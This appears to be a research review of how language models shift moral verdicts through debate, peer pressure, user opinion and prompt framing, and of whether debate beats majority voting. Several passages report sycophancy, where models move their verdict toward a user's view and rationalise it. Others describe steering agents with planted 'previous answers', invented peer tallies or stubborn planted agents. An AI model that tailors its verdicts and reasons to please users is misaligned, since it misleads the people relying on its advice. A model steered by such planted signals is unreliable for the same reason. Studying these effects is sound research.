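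The ratings seem to reflect something people recognise. Human participants judged about 1 per cent of the arguments for how utilitarian they were, and their average judgements correlated with the models' scores at 0.58.

### Groups of people

Human groups show a similar shift, which Anita Keshmirian had earlier studied with Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami. According to the study's highlights, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021), the judgements groups reached by consensus were more utilitarian than those of individuals, but the discussion did not change what participants thought individually. People consented to a group judgement they did not necessarily accept themselves, which the highlights call a normative conformity effect.

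The models differed on this point because their private ratings moved. If a model had merely gone along with its peer, its rating should have dropped back once the peer could no longer see it. In the discussion about the two children, one copy's private rating was higher than any it had given in public.

However, a person giving a private rating has left the group and can think again, perhaps after a break, while a model answers a prompt that contains the whole discussion, including its own latest messages in favour of a high score. Qian found that Qwen was far more likely to choose an answer once it had stated it, so a copy that has argued for a 6 and then gives a 6 in private may be repeating itself. A stricter test of whether the arguments are persuasive would be to show them to a fresh copy, with all the scores removed, and ask it to rate the act.

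The proposed causes also differ. People in groups felt less stressed after responding to the dilemmas, and Keshmirian and colleagues connect this with shared responsibility, which makes it easier to endorse harming one person. They also cite analyses in which human groups became more sensitive to consequences, while their sensitivity to norms and their reluctance to act stayed roughly the same. Rokosz, Białek and colleagues (2025) compared how utilitarian the moral judgements of individuals and groups are. If the human effect comes from greater attention to consequences, even people who value norms could consider it an improvement, because groups give norms about as much weight as individuals do.

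Language models may have learned from accounts of people deliberating that groups discuss hard choices more calmly and accept more compromises than individuals do. This explanation doesn't require models to feel stress or want to share blame, and nobody has shown that they do. The classifiers' results fit the explanation but don't test it.

### Would thinking longer have done the same?

The solo and group conditions differed in more than the presence of a peer. The solo model answered once, while each copy in a group answered seven times, counting the private rating. Only the groups had instructions to look for a consensus. Either difference might have changed the ratings even if the copies did not influence each other.

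Reconsidering a question can be enough to change a model's answer, as it was for GPT-4o in experiments by Hao and colleagues. Announcing a debate can also be enough, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen found Gemini especially sensitive to such announcements.

An instruction to reach consensus might pull ratings towards the middle of the scale, where they seem balanced and offend neither side. It shouldn't favour high ratings over low ones, since two copies can agree on a 2 as easily as on a 6. But the models' average solo ratings of personal dilemmas ran from 2.66 for GPT-4.1 to 3.56 for QwQ, all below the midpoint of 4, so a drift towards the middle would raise them and look like a utilitarian shift. Such a drift could also explain the null result for impersonal dilemmas, if the solo ratings there were already close to the middle. It can't explain the one pair whose ratings rose past 4 to 6 and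 7, though that is a single case.

To address the problem of reconsideration, Keshmirian and colleagues describe a self-reflection control in which a single model repeatedly criticised and revised its own reasoning. Their summary of the results gives no figure for this control, but their other follow-up experiments provide some indirect evidence.

In one experiment, researchers told copies of a model to reason in a deontological or a utilitarian way, then compared their ratings from the first round of discussion with those from the end. Both sets of ratings came from within the discussion, so the announcement of a group task can't explain the difference. Pairs in which both copies reasoned deontologically moved 0.377 towards accepting harm, while pairs with one copy of each kind moved 0.323 away from it. The direction of the change depended on how the copies were paired. Both kinds of pair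 had the same chance to reconsider, so repetition alone doesn't push ratings towards accepting harm.

Pairs of different models support the same conclusion. Two copies of one model shifted towards accepting harm by 0.29, whereas pairs of different models shifted away from it by 0.30. Mixing models does not reliably prevent the shift towards accepting harm, however, because pairs of models of different sizes have a listed shift of 1.40 in that direction. The researchers recommend building dissent into groups of models, and the result for pairs with opposed moral outlooks supports this better than the results for mixed models do.

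### Neither an average nor an error

Averaging cannot produce a shift like this. If two copies start with ratings of 2 and 3, any compromise between them lies in that range. Copies of one model draw their opening ratings from the same distribution, so averaging two or three of them makes the result less variable but does not change its expected value, which did change in the personal dilemmas.

The group also does not seem to exaggerate the leaning it started with. The models on average disapproved of the personal acts when alone, so exaggeration would usually have lowered their ratings. These are averages over many dilemmas, though, and the models may have started out in favour on some of them.

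Calling the shift a mistake assumes that the solo ratings were right, or at least better. A utilitarian could reply that the models rated direct harm too harshly when alone and that discussion corrected this. If the models, like many people, judge poisoning a patient more harshly than pressing a button that kills the same patient, a rise in ratings confined to personal dilemmas narrows that gap. Some philosophers attribute the gap to an emotional reaction with no moral significance, while others think it matters a great deal whether someone harms a victim directly.

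The rise in ratings would count in the group's favour if its members had raised considerations that a single copy had missed and changed their ratings because of them, but against it if the ratings rose merely because two copies were talking. The contrast between personal and impersonal dilemmas doesn't show which happened, because good arguments and conversational drift could each affect one kind of dilemma more than the other. Either way, people who deploy a group of models can't learn what it will conclude by testing a single copy.

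### Populations that see only votes

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) simulated populations of 50 agents that never conversed. All the agents in a population ran the same language model, and each supported one of two opposed positions. At each step, the software picked one agent at random, showed it a shuffled list of the positions that the other 49 supported, and asked which one it wanted to support. The prompt contained no arguments and did not mention the agent's own current position.

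The study tested nine models on 100 pairs of positions. Many of the pairs were moral or political, such as rehabilitative against punitive justice, or a right to die against preserving life at all costs. Six were trivial, such as pizza against pasta. The models included Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, all with extended reasoning switched off or set to its minimum.

The balance of opinion, m, is the number of agents supporting the first position minus the number supporting the second, divided by the total. An even split gives m = 0 and a unanimous group gives 1 or −1. If 15 agents support the first position and 35 the second, m is −0.4. For almost every model and pair of positions, one formula fitted the probability that an agent would choose the first position:

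P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through zero. The number β measures the pull of the majority, and h measures the model's own leaning, where positive values favor the first position. When β is 0, the model chooses at random. When β is large, even a small imbalance in m + h makes the choice nearly certain.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. The agent then chooses its preferred position 69 per cent of the time if the others are evenly split, but only 4 per cent of the time if they all support the other position. With a stronger leaning (h = 0.4), the figures are 83 and 8 per cent.

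The formula means that the log odds of choosing the first position are 2β(m + h). It resembles the statistical model that Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted to the Reddit debates, but it has no term for inertia, because an agent that doesn't know its earlier answer can't stick to it.

A population's final position often depended on how its members' views were split at the start. One of the pairs set "gender self-identification" against "biological sex classification". When populations of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents began evenly divided, they always moved towards self-identification. When 35 agents began in favour of biological sex classification, some runs moved towards that position and others towards self-identification. When 45 did, almost every run ended with the population supporting biological sex classification.

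This did not happen with every question or model. Populations of the same model returned to favoring renewable energy over fossil fuels from any starting point. Populations of Llama 3.1 8B agents also returned to their usual side on the gender question.

### When an opposing majority lasts

A population comes to rest when the balance of opinion reproduces itself. If the current balance is m, the average balance among newly updated answers is 2P(m) − 1, which equals tanh[β(m + h)]. A resting point therefore satisfies

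m = tanh[β(m + h)]

Physicists use this equation for a magnet whose atoms tend to line up with their neighbours while an outside field pulls them all in one direction. In the population, the majority corresponds to the neighbours and the model's leaning corresponds to the field.

The table below follows two imaginary populations with β = 2. Both start with 95 per cent of their agents on the side the model does not prefer. For simplicity, all agents update at once and the balance takes its expected value.

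| Updates | Balance if h = 0.2 | Balance if h = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| 1 | −0.89 | −0.76 |
| 2 | −0.88 | −0.62 |
| 3 | −0.88 | −0.41 |
| 4 | −0.87 | −0.02 |
| 5 | −0.87 | 0.64 |
| 6 | −0.87 | 0.97 |

With the weaker leaning, the population settles at about −0.87, so 94 per cent of the agents still support the position the model leans against. With the stronger leaning, enough agents leave the majority at each update to weaken its influence on the next, until most agents support the position the model leans towards.

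The boundary between the two cases is the leaning at which the opposing resting point disappears. On a graph, resting points are the places where the curve tanh[β(m + h)] meets the straight line m. As h grows, the curve moves until it only touches the line on the opposing side, and beyond that they no longer meet there. Where they touch they have the same slope, and the slope of the line is 1. The slope of the curve is β(1 − tanh²), and since tanh equals m at a resting point, this gives

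β(1 − m²) = 1, so m = ±√(1 − 1/β)

Putting the opposing value of m back into the equation for a resting point gives the critical leaning:

h = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × arctanh √(1 − 1/β)

where arctanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its arctanh is 0.881, so the boundary is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. A leaning of 0.2 is below it and a leaning of 0.4 is above it. If β is 1 or less, no opposing majority can last, however weak the leaning.

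A population whose leaning is below the boundary can settle on the position its members disfavour, but it doesn't have to. For β = 2 and h = 0.2, this happens only if the balance starts below about −0.43, meaning that roughly 72 per cent or more of the agents already support that position. A smaller majority for that position dissolves. Because each choice is partly random, a trapped population could also escape eventually by chance, but this can take extremely long.

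De Marzo and colleagues estimated β and h for each combination and checked which fell inside the boundary. More than 60 per cent of the pairs fell inside it for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for Gemini and about 30 per cent for the GPT model. They then chose 20 pairs at random for each model and started populations from strongly opposing majorities. The boundary correctly separated the pairs where the majority lasted from those where it collapsed.

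The percentages describe a list that the researchers compiled, so they don't estimate how many real moral questions carry the same risk. They also depend on the prompt. The curve kept its shape across five versions of the instructions, but β and h changed enough that some pairs could cross the boundary.

Larger models tended to follow the majority more closely than smaller ones from the same family, although the difference was pronounced only for Qwen2.5. De Marzo and colleagues cite an earlier paper by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, which found that more advanced models follow majorities more closely. One explanation is that a more capable model makes better use of its prompt, which here contains only other agents' positions.

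### After the dissenters leave

To create an opposing majority, De Marzo and colleagues added agents that never changed their position and later removed them. On the gender question, 35 of these fixed agents switched a population of 50 ordinary Gemma agents to the opposing position, and the population stayed there after the fixed agents were removed. On the energy question, even 225 fixed agents had no lasting effect.

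For β = 2 and h = 0.2, the equations give a tipping point of about 0.4 stubborn agents per ordinary agent, or 20 for 50 ordinary agents. Once the ordinary agents have switched, their own majority keeps them there. With h at 0.4, enough stubborn agents could still turn the population, but it would return to its preferred side after they left. In some measured cases, a stubborn group smaller than 10 per cent was enough to turn the population.

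Two populations with the same members and the same number of stubborn agents can hold opposite positions because of what happened to them earlier. The agents remember nothing, so the past affects them only through the list of current positions, which each agent reads before answering.

An agent responds to the majority it sees, which may differ from the real one. De Marzo and colleagues point out that a minority could make itself look larger by posting more often, and that someone could get a single agent to take a position it would otherwise reject by showing it an invented list of peers.

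### What "misaligned" means in these experiments

In this research, a population is misaligned when it holds the position opposite to the one it reaches from an even split. The term means only that the population's position conflicts with the model's own leaning, whichever position is right. If a model's leaning on a moral question were mistaken, a misaligned population would hold the correct view. The term also applies to nonmoral choices, such as when a population that prefers pizza gets stuck on pasta.

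The leaning, h, is also not quite what a model would say alone. De Marzo and colleagues define it as the bias in a collective setting and estimate it from agents that see a list of other agents' positions. In their tests with populations of 20 to 500, the estimated leaning tended to shrink as the list grew longer, while the majority's influence stayed the same or rose slightly. They infer that larger groups are at least as easy to trap as groups of 50.

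Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that interaction can magnify individual biases, create new ones or overturn individual preferences, and that these effects change nonlinearly with group size. This is another reason not to infer a group's preference from its members' preferences or from a smaller group's. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had earlier found that populations of models developed shared conventions and collective biases through local interactions. A convention differs from a moral judgement, because a group can have a good reason to agree on a name for something even when no name is more correct than another.

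The design gives majorities about as much influence as they could have. An agent sees only its peers' votes and two labels, such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice", with no case to consider and no reasons for either side. In the Reddit debates, each model also had the details of a dispute, its own previous verdict and its peers' explanations. Inertia as strong as GPT-4.1's would make it harder for a majority to win over agents that began on the model's preferred side.

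The outcome also depends on the agents' initial answers. If 50 copies of a model first answered independently, most would choose the position the model prefers. Unless the model had hardly any leaning, an opposing majority large enough to pull the group away from that position would need an outside cause, such as planted agents or misleading information. Collecting independent answers before showing anyone a tally therefore gives some protection against such a shift, provided the agents have not already been copying one another elsewhere.

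## What makes a model give way on a moral question?

Unlike the agents in the simulated populations, a model in a debate can see how its peers defend their answers and how far those answers are from its own. Several experiments vary one such feature at a time. Some test the influence of other models, and others test the influence of a user or of how someone tells the story. A model may treat a user differently from a peer, so a result about one may not hold for the other.

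### Nearby and distant views

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Baihui Wang and Bernard Koch gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas. In one, a hospital short of beds must choose between a single young adult and a middle-aged parent of three. The models answered with a digit from 1 (strongly prefer the young adult) to 7 (strongly prefer the parent). For seven of the models, the researchers could get the probability of each digit, so they could detect a change in confidence even when the top answer stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does not expose these probabilities, so they asked it each question 20 times and counted how often it gave each digit.

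In the first experiment, the prompt reminded the model of its answer and added a one- or two-sentence argument for a different point on the scale. For example, a model that had answered 5 read that choosing the young adult would probably save more years of life. GPT-4o had written this argument to support a 1, four points from the model's answer.

Most of the models moved readily towards views two points away from their own. Claude's probability for its original answer fell by 54 percentage points on average, and its probability for the answer argued for rose by 39. When the other view was four points away, the probability of Claude's original answer fell by 35 percentage points, but almost none of that went to the answer argued for. Of the eight models, only DeepSeek-V3.2 moved more in response to distant views than to near ones.

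Wang and Koch compare this to the "latitude of acceptance" in social psychology, the range of views around their own that people will accept. They estimated that this range ended at 2.3 points for Phi-4, 3.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 3.6 for GPT-4o, 4.1 for Claude and 4.5 for GPT-5.4. They could not determine from the data where it ended for the other three models. Newer models may therefore consider a wider range of views, but the margins of error overlap.

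The drop at long distances depends partly on how one measures it. The arguments never named a number, so a model that moved from 5 to 3 after reading an argument for a 1 had missed the target. Wang and Koch therefore also measured how much of the distance the model's average answer covered. Qwen-3.7-Max covered half of it when the other view was at most two points away and 21 per cent when it was at least four points away. Both are roughly one point on the scale, so a short argument may have moved this model by about a point, whatever its target. Claude moved slightly less for distant views, by roughly 0.6 of a point compared with 0.8 for close ones.

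Distant arguments might also have been worse. To check, Wang and Koch had Claude rate the quality of all 546 arguments without showing it the distances. Controlling for these ratings, along with length and tone, changed the estimated effect of distance by less than a fifth.

They then repeated the experiment with 17 factual questions and found no clear effect of distance in three of four models. They conclude that the pattern is specific to moral judgement, but acknowledge that 17 questions are few. They had also kept only questions that all four models already answered correctly with some confidence. Most of the models hardly moved on these at any distance, which left little room for nearby views to move them more than distant ones. The pattern may depend on whether a question is open or settled, since Huang and colleagues found that models were also hard to shift on moral scenarios with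 a clear answer. Factual questions on which the models are unsure would make a fairer comparison.

### An answer the model never gave

In the second experiment, the researchers chose a number and falsely told the model, without giving any argument, that "your previous answer to this question was: 3", or whatever the number was. Other versions of the prompt attributed the number to the user or to another AI assistant. The table shows how often the model then gave that number a higher probability than its original answer.

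| Model | "Your" answer | The user's answer | Another AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41% | 13% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 14% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 18% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% |

Every model adopted the number more often when the prompt called it the model's own than when the prompt attributed it to another AI. No model adopted the number more often when it was attributed to the user than when it was called the model's own, though that might be expected if flattering the user were the main cause. In a smaller test, GPT-4o adopted the number in 81 per cent of trials when the prompt called it the model's own and in 11 per cent when the prompt called it "an earlier response".

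GPT-4o stuck to answers it had never given because the prompt labelled them as its own. Debate software also labels a model's earlier messages as its own when it resends them. Some of the inertia that Sachdeva and van Nuenen measured in GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, may therefore be a response to the label and have little to do with the reasons behind its first verdict.

The low figures for the newer models do not hold for every prompt. When the prompt told GPT-5.4 to consider a given position "and evaluate it carefully", the model adopted that position in 85 per cent of trials. It may have taken this as an instruction about what to answer, so the result could reflect obedience more than persuasion.

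Wang and Koch then argued for the model's original answer in the trials where it had adopted the planted one. GPT-4o still favoured the planted answer in 26 per cent of these trials, Claude in 47 per cent and Qwen-2.5 in 86 per cent. Claude had adopted the planted answer in only about a fifth of trials, probably those where its original preference was weakest, so its 47 per cent is weak evidence of how it would treat answers it holds firmly.

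### Three peers for or against

The third experiment is the closest to a debate. A model rated a dilemma and gave its reasons. Three copies of the same model then replied in turn, each instructed to defend a fixed rating, and the first model answered again. The table shows how often the first model ended up giving its original answer a probability below 50 per cent. The experiment left out Claude because of the cost.

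| Model | All 3 peers support | 2 support, 1 opposes | 1 supports, 2 oppose | All 3 oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5% | 2% | 2% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13% | 9% | 9% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 10% | 3% | 43% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 17% | 11% | 9% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% | 10% | 19% | 60% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 20% | 56% | 90% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 35% | 66% | 85% | 93% |

Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, the two less capable models, gave way more often with each additional peer that disagreed. The other five mostly kept their answer as long as one peer supported it, and abandoned it much more often when none did. Wang and Koch point out that people also conform to a unanimous group but resist when they have one ally.

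The first column shows that models changed their first answer in 5 to 35 per cent of trials even when all three peers supported their view. A supporting peer could defend a stronger or weaker version of that view, and a model that moved from 5 to 6 after reading it would count as having conformed. The figures therefore overstate how often models changed which option they judged better.

Peers with distant ratings had less influence here too. But the Claude judge also scored their arguments lower, from an average of 3.96 out of 7 at a distance of zero to 2.64 at a distance of six, so argument quality may explain some of the effect.

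### A user with an opinion

In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, studied how users influence models' moral judgements. They define moral robustness as the capacity to reason soundly about moral questions over time and across contexts. A robust model changes its judgement when given morally relevant information, but not when only irrelevant details change.

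Researchers simulated 48,000 conversations in which a scripted user talked with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 Pro. In one dilemma, the user needs supplies for a charity event and can afford only goods made in sweatshops. The user mentions a reason for buying them and a reason against, then asks, "So what do I do?" Across 200 such dilemmas, they varied the order of the two reasons, whether both came in one message, whether the user stated an opinion, and whether anything new came up before the final question.

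Gemini 3.1 Pro scored every reply from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it). Its scores exactly matched those of human raters in 86 per cent of a sample, while the two raters matched each other in 94 per cent.

A remark about the weather made no practical difference to the models' advice. A relevant new constraint, such as having ten minutes until the event starts, shifted the advice by up to 0.66 points on average. The user's opinion shifted it by 0.04 to 0.13 points, or 2 to 6.5 per cent of the scale, in the two Gemini models and GPT, and had no significant effect on Claude. Even in the most responsive models, a relevant fact could shift the advice about five times as much as the user's opinion. Advice on individual dilemmas moved by as much as 1.5 points, but each conversation was run only once, so some of the largest shifts may be due to chance.

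### Reasons that follow the verdict

Most tests of sycophancy check whether a model changes its answer to suit the user. Tennant and colleagues call this moral verdict sycophancy. They distinguish it from moral deliberative sycophancy, where the model also fits its justification to the user's view. For example, when a user is deciding whether to buy goods made in a sweatshop, the model gives the best case for whichever choice the user leans towards.

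If a model can argue convincingly for its verdict whether the facts of the case or the user's opinion determined it, readers can infer little about the cause from the argument. For example, if a model writes a convincing justification 95 per cent of the time when the facts determined its verdict and 90 per cent of the time when the user's opinion did, reading one raises the odds that the facts were decisive by a factor of only 95/90, or about 1.06. The researchers used a better test, changing only the user's opinion and checking whether the verdict changed.

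They also had a language model flag replies that seemed to rationalise the user's view. It flagged more replies when the user had stated an opinion, especially right after the user stated it, and more from the models whose verdicts moved most. In one flagged reply, Gemini suggested that an artist think of a conventional job as a "patron" instead of as giving up.

The flags for rationalising are weaker evidence than the shift in verdicts. The flagging prompt gave "Since you have decided to proceed" as an example of rationalising, but a model might write that just to acknowledge what the user had said. Some replies were also flagged when the user had stated no opinion. The experiments show that a user's opinion can change a model's verdict, and make it plausible that the model's justification changes too.

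Tennant and colleagues did not test whether models tailor their reasons to peers, but the same caution applies to the explanations models give in debates.

### The same dilemma presented differently

The order of the two reasons had no significant effect when the user gave both in one message. When the user gave one, waited for a reply and then gave the other, all four models leaned towards the second reason. Tennant and colleagues found that reversing the order switched the recommendation between acting and not acting in 13 to 22 per cent of cases. Splitting the reasons over several turns changed it in 10 to 24 per cent.

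Some of these reversals would have happened anyway, because commercial models can answer the same prompt differently even at their most predictable setting. But random reversals would not favour the later reason so consistently. This pattern is surprising, because inertia should have made a model keep the advice it gave after the first reason. So a model that resists a peer's verdict may still give extra weight to the latest point a user raises. The order effects in the Reddit debates were different, because the order there determined which model answered first.

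*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, by Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva, includes a direct measure of random variation. They asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B about 2,939 disputes from the same Reddit forum, presenting each original post three times before making small changes to it.

| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the researchers asked again | 8.3% |
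| A trivial detail, such as the weather | 7.5% |
| A sentence that presents someone in a better or worse light | 10.8% |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% |
| The position of the instructions, moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| The order of the reply, with the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| The format, with free advice in place of fixed verdicts | 55.0% |

The last three figures come from a sample of 100 posts with equal numbers of four verdicts, so they are not strictly comparable with the others. Such a sample contains many verdicts that change easily. Across the changes to the stories, "no one at fault" changed to another verdict 54 per cent of the time, and "the other party is at fault" only 9 per cent of the time.

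In one post, a man whose girlfriend gets anxious from caffeine asks whether he was wrong to question her decision to drink tea. Three of the four models first said that no one was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. On average, self-justification like this raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. A sentence reporting that other people blamed the narrator raised it by 4.3 points.

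Models judged confident narrators slightly less favourably, while users in the DeepMind study moved most models slightly closer to their own view. The first task was to judge past conduct, and the second was to advise on what to do next. A model's sycophancy in one setting poorly predicts how it will behave in another.

Models changed their verdicts most often on dilemmas where their answers already varied across 15 runs of the identical prompt. This fits Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's finding that peers had the most influence on answers a model sometimes gave unprompted. Four models that used extended reasoning still changed 19.4 per cent of their verdicts when the prompt's format varied. Their verdicts were least stable on dilemmas where they checked their own conclusions while reasoning, probably because hard dilemmas cause both the checking and the instability.

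Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the models' explanations are rationalisations of the verdict, because the explanations' vocabulary and confidence changed with the format of the prompt. No user argued for a position in those tests, so a model can rationalise its verdict even without pressure to agree with someone.

### Longer exchanges

The length of a debate can matter as well as its content. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models from different companies argue for ten rounds and compared their answers before and after. They chose 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety questions on which the models disagreed. In the safety questions, one model was willing to answer a request that the other refused.

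After the debates, GPT-5 changed its choice between two opposing statements in 54.7 per cent of cases and DeepSeek V3.1 in 44.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B changed theirs in about a quarter. When the researchers told the debate partner to persuade with facts and research, GPT-5's rate rose to 72.7 per cent, while the others' rates stayed about the same or fell.

These rates are far higher than Qian found for newer models on survey questions, where most final answers matched the first ones. Geng's models began in disagreement and tried to persuade each other, which probably explains much of the difference. The rates combine moral dilemmas with safety questions. Geng and colleagues report that Claude often refused the safety requests and convinced its partner that they might be harmful, so GPT-5 may have changed some answers because it grew more cautious about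 the requests. The design also had no self-reflection control.

The researchers also asked the models to act on their views, for example by deciding as a city official whether to allow a street performance that lacked some of its permits. In longer tests of one-way persuasion with GPT-5 and Claude, stated opinions shifted early, while actions kept changing throughout the exchange. In the debates, Claude's actions also changed more often than its stated opinions, in 40 per cent of cases compared with 25 per cent. Two models that agree on a verdict may therefore still be changing what they would do about it.

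A model's views can shift even without an opponent. After Grok 4 read long political texts, it changed its position on 27.2 per cent of 51 policy questions. Geng and colleagues found that masking the sentences most relevant to each question did not consistently reduce the shifts. The general slant of a long text may therefore influence a model's position on a question, apart from anything the text says about that question.

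### When giving way is reasonable

Moral robustness requires a model to change its judgement when it has a good reason to, and a model that never did so would be dogmatic. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model that users' opinions did not significantly move, and it also responded least to relevant new facts. In dilemmas about what an AI agent should do, new reasons for acting moved its advice by only 0.15. This may or may not be a fault, since a model can take a new fact into account without changing its overall advice. In one conversation, a user who was thinking of exposing abuses at a resort added that armed guards would search all departing guests. Claude replied that the user could stay safe for now and still report the abuses from home.

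It can also be reasonable for a model to give more weight to views close to its own. Suppose a model assumes that four in five peers are careful and the rest answer at random. It also assumes that a careful peer has a 10 per cent chance of giving a particular rating two points from the model's own, and a 0.5 per cent chance of giving one four points away. A random peer has about a 14 per cent chance of giving any particular rating on a seven-point scale. A peer two points away is therefore about 74 per cent likely to be careful, and a peer four points away about 12 per cent likely. On these assumptions, the model should largely ignore the distant peer.

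The weakness is that the model judges how careful its peers are by comparing their answers with its own. If its own answer is badly wrong, it will dismiss the peers who could correct it, a problem that Wang and Koch acknowledge. And on dilemmas that divide thoughtful people, a very different answer is weak evidence of carelessness.

They also write that headcount is not a form of evidence, which seems too strong. Their experiment had four participants, so a model with one ally was in an even split, and a model without one was outnumbered three to one. A model that gave each participant's view equal weight would have no reason to switch in the first case and a good reason in the second, which is roughly how the five more capable models behaved. The peers were copies with assigned positions, so their agreement was not evidence, but the model had no way of knowing that.

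Vote counting does not fully explain the results, however. The probability GPT-4o assigned to its first answer rose by 27 percentage points with one supporter and two opponents, but by only 13 with three supporters. Supporters who preferred a slightly different rating may have caused some of this difference.

A user's opinion can also carry information. Someone buying supplies for a charity may know things about it that they haven't mentioned. Some of the sentences that van Nuenen and Sachdeva added to the Reddit posts were evidence too, such as a remark that the other person had done this before. A peer that has read the same text as the model has no such private knowledge, so its verdict can count only as another assessment of the same facts.

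The effect of attribution is much harder to defend. GPT-4o dropped its own answer in 91 per cent of trials when given a bare number labelled "your previous answer", but in only 17 per cent when the same kind of number came from another AI. A model's real earlier answer would be some evidence, but it comes from the same source as its current judgement and should count for about as much as asking again, so it can't justify this difference.

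The effect of order is no easier to justify, because the model has the same two reasons by the end of the conversation, whichever came first. Tennant and colleagues compare a model that changes its verdict with the order to one that claims 3 + 1 = 4 but 1 + 3 = 5. The comparison is imperfect because a dilemma, unlike a sum, may have several acceptable answers. If buying the sweatshop goods and refusing to buy them are both defensible, a model that recommends each on different occasions has not necessarily made a mistake. But if it recommends buying them whenever the budget is mentioned last and refusing whenever the sweatshops are mentioned last, its advice is not evidence that either option is better.

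## When answers can be checked, does debate move models towards the right one?

On questions with an answer key, researchers can compare a group's rate of agreement with its accuracy. The models and the way they exchange answers are much the same as in moral debates, so factual tests show how reaching agreement through debate affects accuracy. If debate often leads models to a shared wrong answer on exam questions, it is hard to trust the agreement it produces on questions without an answer key.

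### Debate against a simple vote

In 2023, Du and colleagues reported gains from debate on all six of their tasks, and other teams soon reported gains with their own versions. But many later studies compared debate only with a single answer from one model. A debate uses many model calls, and taking the most common of several answers from one model also tends to improve accuracy, without any discussion.

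If a model gets a question right 60 per cent of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, the majority of five separate answers will be right 68 per cent of the time. If it gets the question right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority will be right 32 per cent of the time. Voting makes the model's most common answer even more common, which helps if that answer is usually right.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, measured how much of debate's gain comes from this effect. Five copies of a model answered seven sets of questions, and the researchers compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after debate. They tried nine versions of debate, which differed in length and in who saw whose answers. The table gives average accuracy for two models from 2024, using the best version of debate for each.

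| Model | One answer | Best debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

On arithmetic, a vote among copies of Qwen on their first answers was right 99 per cent of the time. When every copy then read every other copy's answer, this fell to 76 per cent, and to 67 per cent in longer debates. Debate beat voting in a few cases, such as Qwen's answers to questions on professional medicine. Choi and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, debate does not change a copy's expected accuracy.

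Other comparisons mostly agree. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models and found that debate beat a single answer by 3 to 7 percentage points on three of four tasks, but had no advantage over a vote on nine separate answers, which took about as much compute. Almost all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate slightly beat voting on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

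*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) collected 516 multi-agent set-ups from nine published studies. On average, these scored 4.2 percentage points lower than repeated sampling or single-model methods with a matched budget. Only 51 beat a method that used at least as much of the resources being compared, while 356 did no better than one that used the same amount or less. The published figures were not enough to classify the other 109. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these results don't represent the whole literature. They do show that debate's advantage over a single answer is weak evidence that the discussion itself helps.

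### Second thoughts and other people's answers

A model may change its answer because of its peers or because it reconsiders on its own, and a vote doesn't show which. Hao and colleagues separated the two effects. Five copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a collection of hard multiple-choice exam questions, and disagreed on about a fifth of them. For 1,040 of the disputed questions, the researchers asked each copy again in three separate calls.

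In one call, the self-reflection control, the copy received only its own earlier answer and an instruction to reconsider. In another, it also received the other four copies' answers, and in the third, their reasoning as well. All three calls started from the same first answer, so the researchers could compare how the same copy responded with and without input from the others.

When reconsidering alone, the copies changed 37 per cent of their 5,200 answers. The researchers counted a change as conformity only if the copy had kept its answer when alone but switched to a peer's answer after seeing the peers' answers without reasons. This happened with 960 of the 3,277 answers that the copies had kept when alone, or 29.3 per cent. The solo control greatly reduced the count, because more than half of the answers that changed when copies saw their peers' answers had also changed when they saw none.

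Of the 960 adoptions, 349 went from a wrong answer to the right one, 295 went from the right answer to a wrong one, and 316 went from one wrong answer to another. In a further 487 cases, a copy kept its answer until it read its peers' reasoning and then adopted one of their answers. Slightly more of these changes went from right to wrong (166) than from wrong to right (146).

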